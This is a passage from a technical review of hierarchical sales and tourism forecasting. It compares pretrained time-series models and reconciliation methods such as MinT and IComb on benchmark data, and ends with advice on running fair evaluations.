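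The average error of Chronos-2 rose steadily as the number of exact duplicates grew, even though duplicates contain no new information. Removing the 30 duplicates in the 555-series tourism data before joint forecasting would be an easy precaution.

None of these tests involves a sum. A delayed copy reveals the target's future, whereas knowing that T = A + B only restricts which forecasts can be right together. A model could be poor at delays and still good at sums, especially if it was trained on artificial sums. The tests do show that a model given a related series won't necessarily use it well.

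### Factors from the upper levels

In *Forecasting with Factor-Augmented Time Series Foundation Models*, Jing, Jang and colleagues (2026) first extract the common patterns to support the pretrained model. A separate statistical model, a dynamic factor model, splits each series into factors such as trend, yearly and weekly seasons, and event effects. It then forecasts these factors, and the pretrained model receives them as known covariates.

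The main dataset comes from Amazon's supply chain. It has 155 daily series in a four-level tree, with 1, 3, 12 and 139 series from top to bottom. Jing and colleagues forecast up to 298 days ahead from 17 dates. For the 139 bottom series, Chronos-2 had these root mean squared errors:

| Extra inputs | Up to 128 days ahead | More than 128 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2789 | 0.2946 |
| Event calendar | 0.2678 | 0.2820 |
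| Event calendar and histories of the series above | 0.2661 | 0.2835 |
| Factors from the bottom level only | 0.2626 | 0.2787 |
| Factors from the three upper levels | 0.2553 | 0.2773 |
| Factors from all four levels | 0.2623 | 0.2784 |

Adding the histories of the parent series to the event calendar barely improved the forecasts, but adding factors extracted from those same parents helped. One likely reason is that the factors extend over the forecast period, so Chronos-2 does not have to forecast the parents itself. A company could therefore fit the factor model to a few upper-level series and use the factors to forecast thousands of items below them.

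If parent and child series share the same factors, their forecasts are based on more similar information, which should reduce one cause of incoherence. But the model still forecasts each series separately, and the main results cover accuracy, not coherence.

The factors also let planners adjust forecasts, for example by raising the trend. When Chronos-2 received the adjusted trend as a covariate, its forecast rose by less than the planner had specified. If the response varies across series, such an adjustment could make the forecasts less coherent. In another version, Chronos-2 predicts only the factor model's errors, which are added to that model's forecast. This version followed the adjustment closely but was less accurate at the lower levels.

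### TimesFM-3, Timestral and coherence

Newer models also exchange information between series. *t₀* (2026) describes Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and TimesFM-3 as alternating between attention over time and attention across series. Google's TimesFM-3 (Jain and Sen, 2026) has 330 million parameters, scales each series separately and outputs nine quantiles. Its announcement reports accuracy on three benchmarks but no coherence errors.

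Timestral is a family of models from the French company Mistral. *Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues, 2026) reports the best scores among the compared models on all three benchmarks, and even the version with 28 million parameters is more accurate than Chronos-2. The models are trained on quantile loss alone, with no additional objective that could reward coherence. The benchmarks do not measure coherence either, because they score each series against its own outcome.

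Timestral's scaling may make sums harder to recognise than in Chronos-2. Timestral standardises each patch with the mean and standard deviation of all values up to that point, so the scaling changes along the history. The relationship between the scaled series might be t = 0.5a + 0.9b in an early patch and t = 0.6a + 0.8b in a later one, although T = A + B throughout. It is easy to check whether this matters in practice, because the weights are public and the tourism experiment requires no training.

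## What coherence does to accuracy

Making a global model's forecasts add up can raise or lower their errors. Reconciliation imposes the sums and also mixes forecasts from several levels, so accurate information in one forecast can improve the others. When errors fall, the reason may be this mixing rather than the sums. Nguyen and colleagues separate these two effects, and Hu and Kang adopt the same distinction.

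### Imposing sums and combining information

If each base forecast were the best possible forecast given the history of the whole hierarchy, plus random noise, no forecast would contain useful information that another lacked. Reconciliation could still improve accuracy, because any gap between levels would be noise, and MinT removes as much of that noise as can be inferred from the gap. This improvement would come from the coherence constraint alone. MinT is optimal only when the base forecasts have this form.

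Most global models forecast each series from its own past, so the base forecasts for different series contain different information. Even forecasts that already add up can therefore be improved. Suppose item B sells more than forecast whenever the forecast for item A is high, perhaps because customers buy the two together. The forecast for A then helps to predict B, whether or not the forecasts are coherent. But a projection leaves coherent forecasts unchanged, so it can't use this information to improve them.

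Nguyen and colleagues propose a method called information combination (IComb). It regresses the past values of each series on the past base forecasts of all series, similar to the regression by Ben Taieb and Koo described earlier. Because every regression has the same predictors, the resulting forecasts add up automatically.

They compared the methods on their hidden-factor example, in which a total and its two items depend on one unobserved quantity. In one version, each forecast uses only its own series' past. In the other, the forecast for item B also uses the hidden factor's next value, to represent a forecaster with inside knowledge. The table gives the mean squared error summed over the three series, from 10,000 simulated forecasts.

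| Forecasts | Own past only | Inside knowledge for B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.600 | 7.776 |
| OLS | 8.583 | 7.508 |
| MinT | 8.569 | 4.343 |
| IComb | 8.484 | 3.952 |

When each series is forecast only from its own past, no method could do much better than 8.49. The two items depend on the factor in the same way, so the total's history contains all the information about the factor that the items' histories do, and the best forecast for each item is half the forecast for the total. IComb reaches this solution, while MinT moves about a quarter of the way towards it. The largest possible improvement, however, is only about 1.3%.

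When one forecaster has inside knowledge, unpredictable noise keeps the error from falling below 4, and IComb reaches that limit apart from simulation error. MinT also cuts the error by 44%, although it receives the new information only through the gap between the forecast for the total and the sum of the forecasts for its parts. Most of that gain comes from the one forecaster's knowledge, which the adding-up requirement only passes on to the other forecasts.

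A global model that takes one series at a time as input therefore has more to gain from reconciliation than a network that takes the whole hierarchy. This may be why adding a projection to DeepVAR, which takes every series at once, gave mixed results in the tests described earlier.

### Gains at the bottom, losses at the top

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the methods on monthly Australian tourism data, 112 series covering the country, seven states, 27 zones and 77 regions. They fitted a separate ARIMA model to each series, starting with 120 months of data and moving forward one month at a time. The table shows the change in mean squared error relative to the base forecasts, for forecasts 1 to 12 months ahead.

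| Method | Country | States | Zones | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | +59.1% | +22.5% | +4.0% | 0% |
| OLS | +0.7% | −4.5% | −6.8% | −4.8% |
| WLS | +28.2% | +5.9% | −4.2% | −4.0% |
| MinT, shrunk covariances | +16.1% | +0.4% | −7.2% | −5.7% |
| IComb, ridge regression | −6.3% | −11.5% | −15.1% | −14.1% |

All five methods give coherent forecasts, so coherence cannot explain the differences in their accuracy. The regional forecasts sum to a poor national forecast, and WLS and MinT give that sum too much weight. OLS spreads each correction evenly over many series, which barely changes the national forecast. With exponential smoothing as the base model, MinT again made the national forecast worse, this time by 10%, but improved the zone and regional forecasts by about 3%.

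The IComb row shows the best of six variants for these data, but all six lowered the error averaged over all series, with both base models. All six depend on regularisation. Without it, the same regression gave an average error more than four times that of the ARIMA forecasts and almost 29 times that of the exponential smoothing forecasts. The base models were local, so the experiment does not show how much IComb would improve a global model's forecasts.

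### The same adjustment with local and global models

Zhao and Abolghasemi applied several reconciliation methods to the local and global decision trees they trained on Walmart product hierarchies. The method they call MinT is structural scaling. The table gives scaled absolute errors.

| Model | Adjustment | Total | States | Stores | Average over levels | Average over series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
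| One per series | none | 1.330 | 0.968 | 0.865 | 1.055 | 0.921 |
| | bottom-up | 1.519 | 1.043 | 0.865 | 1.143 | 0.950 |
| | structural scaling | 1.382 | 0.998 | 0.920 | 1.100 | 0.970 |
| One per product | none | 1.160 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.932 | 0.845 |
| | bottom-up | 0.869 | 0.809 | 0.824 | 0.834 | 0.824 |
| | structural scaling | 0.918 | 0.823 | 0.829 | 0.857 | 0.834 |
| One for all | none | 0.773 | 0.806 | 0.907 | 0.829 | 0.876 |
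| | bottom-up | 0.799 | 0.818 | 0.907 | 0.842 | 0.881 |
| | structural scaling | 0.773 | 0.806 | 0.897 | 0.825 | 0.869 |

The last column averages the errors at the three levels, weighted by the number of series in each. The paper's reported average over series cannot match its definition, because for exponential smoothing it is lower than the error at every level.

Replacing the direct forecasts of product totals with sums of the lowest-level forecasts (bottom-up) raised the error by 14% with local models, lowered it by 25% with one model per product, and raised it by 3% with the single model. Structural scaling made the local models' forecasts worse at all three levels but slightly improved the single model's store forecasts. Top-down made the state and store forecasts worse for every model in the study.

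For the product totals, switching from local models to a single global one reduced the error more than any reconciliation method did. But Zhao and Abolghasemi found little statistical difference between local and global models at the total and state levels. Their test compares ranks, so a few products with very large errors may account for much of the difference in the averages. All the results come from one 28-day period.

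### Moving errors around the M5 hierarchy

Sprangers, Mergenthaler Canseco and colleagues (2026), in *The Nixtlaverse*, reconciled forecasts for all 42,840 M5 series. They used three base models: AutoETS, which chooses an exponential smoothing model for each series; a global LightGBM model; and Croston's method, a local method for intermittent demand. Before reconciliation, the largest coherence errors were 1,051 units for AutoETS, 18,071 for LightGBM and 204 for Croston.

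| Adjustment | All series: AutoETS | All series: LightGBM | All series: Croston | Company: AutoETS | Company: LightGBM | Company: Croston |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.031 | 1.476 | 1.047 | 0.653 | 2.163 | 1.457 |
| Bottom-up | 1.029 | 1.653 | 1.047 | 0.677 | 1.723 | 1.439 |
| WLS | 1.033 | 1.321 | not run | 0.672 | 0.605 | not run |

A small coherence error does not mean that forecasts are accurate. Croston's forecasts came closest to adding up across levels, but for the company total their scaled absolute error was much larger than that of AutoETS. Croston's method forecasts the same value for every day, so it misses the weekly pattern at every level.

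Reconciliation barely changed the AutoETS forecasts, whose sums were already close to actual sales. For LightGBM, bottom-up reconciliation improved the company total but raised the error for departments from 1.149 to 5.694. The forecasts were probably much too high for some departments and much too low for others, so their errors partly cancelled in the total. WLS improved LightGBM at every reported level. Its company forecast was more accurate than both the direct forecast and the bottom-up sum, which is possible because WLS also uses the intermediate levels and errors in opposite directions cancel. Sprangers and colleagues conclude that reconciliation redistributes error and does not consistently reduce it.

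LightGBM showed a large gain, but it was a weak model to begin with. In a separate test on the bottom series, its forecasts were worse than simply repeating the previous week's sales. It was untuned, its main inputs were sales from 7, 14 and 28 days earlier, and the listed settings include no scaling of each series. The reconciliation experiment covers a single 28-day period. MinT with a full covariance matrix ran out of memory. The researchers work for Nixtla, which develops the software.

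### Forecasts that already add up

In *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026) compare models that forecast each item in each store and sum the results. Every forecast is therefore coherent, and accuracy differs between levels only because of how the item errors add up. They use data from four retailers: M5, Favorita, a set of breakfast products and six categories from Dominick's, a Chicago grocery chain. They tune LightGBM and a neural network that updates a summary of each item one period at a time, using planned prices and promotions, and also average the two models' forecasts with equal weights.

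The table shows WRMSSE for four of the nine datasets. "Upper levels" are stores and everything above them.

| Data | Upper levels: network | Upper levels: LightGBM | Upper levels: average | Item levels: network | Item levels: LightGBM | Item levels: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominick's cheese | 0.381 | 0.471 | 0.377 | 0.623 | 0.594 | 0.578 |
| Dominick's snacks | 1.241 | 1.040 | 1.071 | 0.545 | 0.516 | 0.508 |
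| M5 | 0.660 | 0.634 | 0.591 | 0.859 | 0.886 | 0.856 |
| Favorita | 0.314 | 0.325 | 0.278 | 0.655 | 0.696 | 0.653 |

On the cheese data, LightGBM was more accurate for items and the network was more accurate for stores and totals. On M5 the results were reversed, so neither model was better at any given level on both datasets.

The average of two coherent forecasts is also coherent, so averaging tests the effect of combining forecasts without changing whether they add up. At the upper levels, the average had a 7% lower error than the better single model on M5 and an 11% lower error on Favorita, but a 3% higher error on snacks. At the item levels, averaging reduced the error on M5 and Favorita by only about 0.3%. This is probably because item-level noise, which neither model can predict, largely cancels in the totals, leaving errors that are shared across items but may differ between the two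 models. Adding a third forecast, from the pretrained model TimesFM with planned prices and promotions as inputs, lowered the error for items in single stores on six of the nine datasets.

Iyer and Dabbeeru also tried a loss that penalised the gap between summed forecasts and summed sales. It raised the network's error in all three comparisons, from 0.583 to 0.655 on average. They summed over the items in each random training batch, whereas the loss described earlier uses S to score forecasts for real stores and departments. After retuning, they kept the penalty on one of nine datasets, at a tenth of its original weight.

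### Related errors and biased forecasts

The one-shop example can explain the pattern in these results. In that example, the direct forecast of the total and the sum of the item forecasts had unrelated errors with variances of 9 and 6, and averaging them gave a variance of 3.6. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best average has a variance of 5.3. At a correlation of 0.8, it is 6.0, no better than the sum alone. If the forecaster wrongly assumes unrelated errors when the correlation is 0.8, the variance is 6.4, and bottom-up would have been better.

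A single global model's forecasts for different levels are likely to have related errors, so forecasts from a different kind of model, or from different inputs, should add more information. It may therefore help to forecast the upper levels with a separate model and reconcile those forecasts with the global model's item forecasts.

Unlike random error, bias does not cancel through averaging. Suppose the forecast for item A is 9 units too low on average, and those for the total T and item B are unbiased. OLS leaves A 6 units too low, but makes T 3 units too low and B 3 units too high. The sum of the squared biases falls from 81 to 54, but the forecasts for T and B are now biased. WLS with a variance of 9 for T and 3 for each item makes T 5.4 units too low.

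A small bias may be worth accepting. In the example with unrelated errors, averaging gives the sum of the item forecasts a weight of 0.6. A bias of b units in that sum raises the mean squared error of the reconciled total from 3.6 to 3.6 + 0.36b². This is still below the direct forecast's 9 if the bias is less than about 3.9 units.

Combining different models also spreads bias. When Iyer and Dabbeeru kept a fifth of the items out of training, LightGBM's forecasts for those items totaled 66% to 93% of actual sales, depending on the dataset, while the network's totaled 89% to 104%. On all five datasets, the network alone was more accurate than the average of the two models. Most of LightGBM's extra error came from its item label, whose values for those items were absent from the training data.

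### How an average can reverse a ranking

The tourism results for ARIMA show how much the measured change in accuracy depends on the way a study averages across levels. The table gives the change in squared error for the same OLS and MinT forecasts, summarised in three ways.

| Average | OLS | MinT |
|---|---|---|
| Squared errors of all series together | −2.4% | +6.0% |
| Percentage changes, each level counting equally | −3.8% | +0.9% |
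| Percentage changes, levels weighted by number of series | −5.2% | −5.5% |

OLS is the most accurate method by the first two measures, and MinT by the third. The national series is only one of 112 but accounts for 48% of the squared error in the base forecasts, so the first measure mostly reflects the national forecast. The third mostly reflects the forecasts for the 77 regions.

The best method in Zhao and Abolghasemi's results also depends on how errors are averaged. The single model with structural scaling has the lowest average error over levels, while one model per product with bottom-up forecasting has the lowest average error over series. A company that plans mainly by store would choose a different method from one that plans by product total.

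In M5, a plain average over series gives the upper levels almost no weight. The seven departments whose LightGBM error rose fivefold under bottom-up add less than 0.001 to the average over 42,840 series. In the Nixtla team's test of bottom-series forecasts, the neural network NHITS had the lowest scaled absolute error of five models (0.874) but by far the highest WRMSSE (1.888). Its forecasts in the last test period summed to only 70% of actual sales, probably because it was trained on absolute error, which leads a model to forecast medians.

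Summing forecasts over time can also change which model is more accurate. On M5, Iyer and Dabbeeru's LightGBM was slightly better than the network on daily forecasts at the upper levels. When they summed all 28 days and averaged over all levels, the network did better, scoring 0.598 against LightGBM's 0.953. Errors that persist in one direction affect such a total more than errors that alternate, because alternating errors partly cancel.

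### What a fair test needs

A test of reconciliation should apply every method to the same base forecasts and include the unadjusted forecasts. Otherwise a better base model can be mistaken for a better reconciliation method. This is especially important for neural networks, because their scores vary with the random seed. On the Dominick's categories, Iyer and Dabbeeru found that changing only the seed gave scores with a standard deviation of 6.3% for a single network and 1.8% for an average of five. Many of the gains from reconciliation are smaller than that. A network that is coherent by construction cannot share base forecasts with other methods, so it should be run with several seeds and compared with the same network without the constraint.

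A comparison should report results at every level, along with the number of series and the ratio of forecast to actual sales at each. The ratio would immediately reveal a problem like the one with NHITS. The comparison should also report the coherence error before adjustment, which shows how much there was to correct. Of the three retail comparisons, only the one by Sprangers and colleagues reports this error for forecasts made separately at each level.

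One test period is not enough to rank forecasting models. On four earlier periods of M5, Iyer and Dabbeeru's average of two models scored 0.658 (lower is better), ahead of LightGBM at 0.697 and the network at 0.709. In the last 28 days of their data, LightGBM came first at 0.551, followed by the average at 0.565 and the network at 0.643. Iyer and Dabbeeru warn that even four to six periods give a statistical test little power, and that neighbouring periods share most of their training data.

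The periods used for the final scores must also not be used to choose settings. In Iyer and Dabbeeru's search, a new setting's improvement on the tuning periods correlated only weakly with its improvement on the next period (0.29 for the network and 0.05 for LightGBM). The same caution applies to choosing a reconciliation method by its past results.

Researchers also have to decide in advance what the forecasts are for. Hu and Kang compared two forecasts for each region, the mean and the 80% quantile, taken from the same set of reconciled distributions for Australian tourism. Over 28 forecast dates, the mean had the lower average squared error (1.31 against 1.49). When a unit of shortage cost four times as much as a unit of excess, the quantile had the lower cost on all 28 dates, averaging 1.67 against 2.61 for the mean. Hu and Kang argue that methods are directly comparable only if they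 apply the same kind of constraint to the same output and have the same goal.

None of the three retail comparisons separates the effect of making forecasts add up from the effect of sharing information across series. One way to separate them would be to train the same network twice, once with each series' own past as input and once with the past of the whole hierarchy, and reconcile both sets of forecasts. If reconciliation helped only the first network, its benefit would come mainly from sharing information, but if it helped both equally, making the forecasts add up would be the more likely cause.
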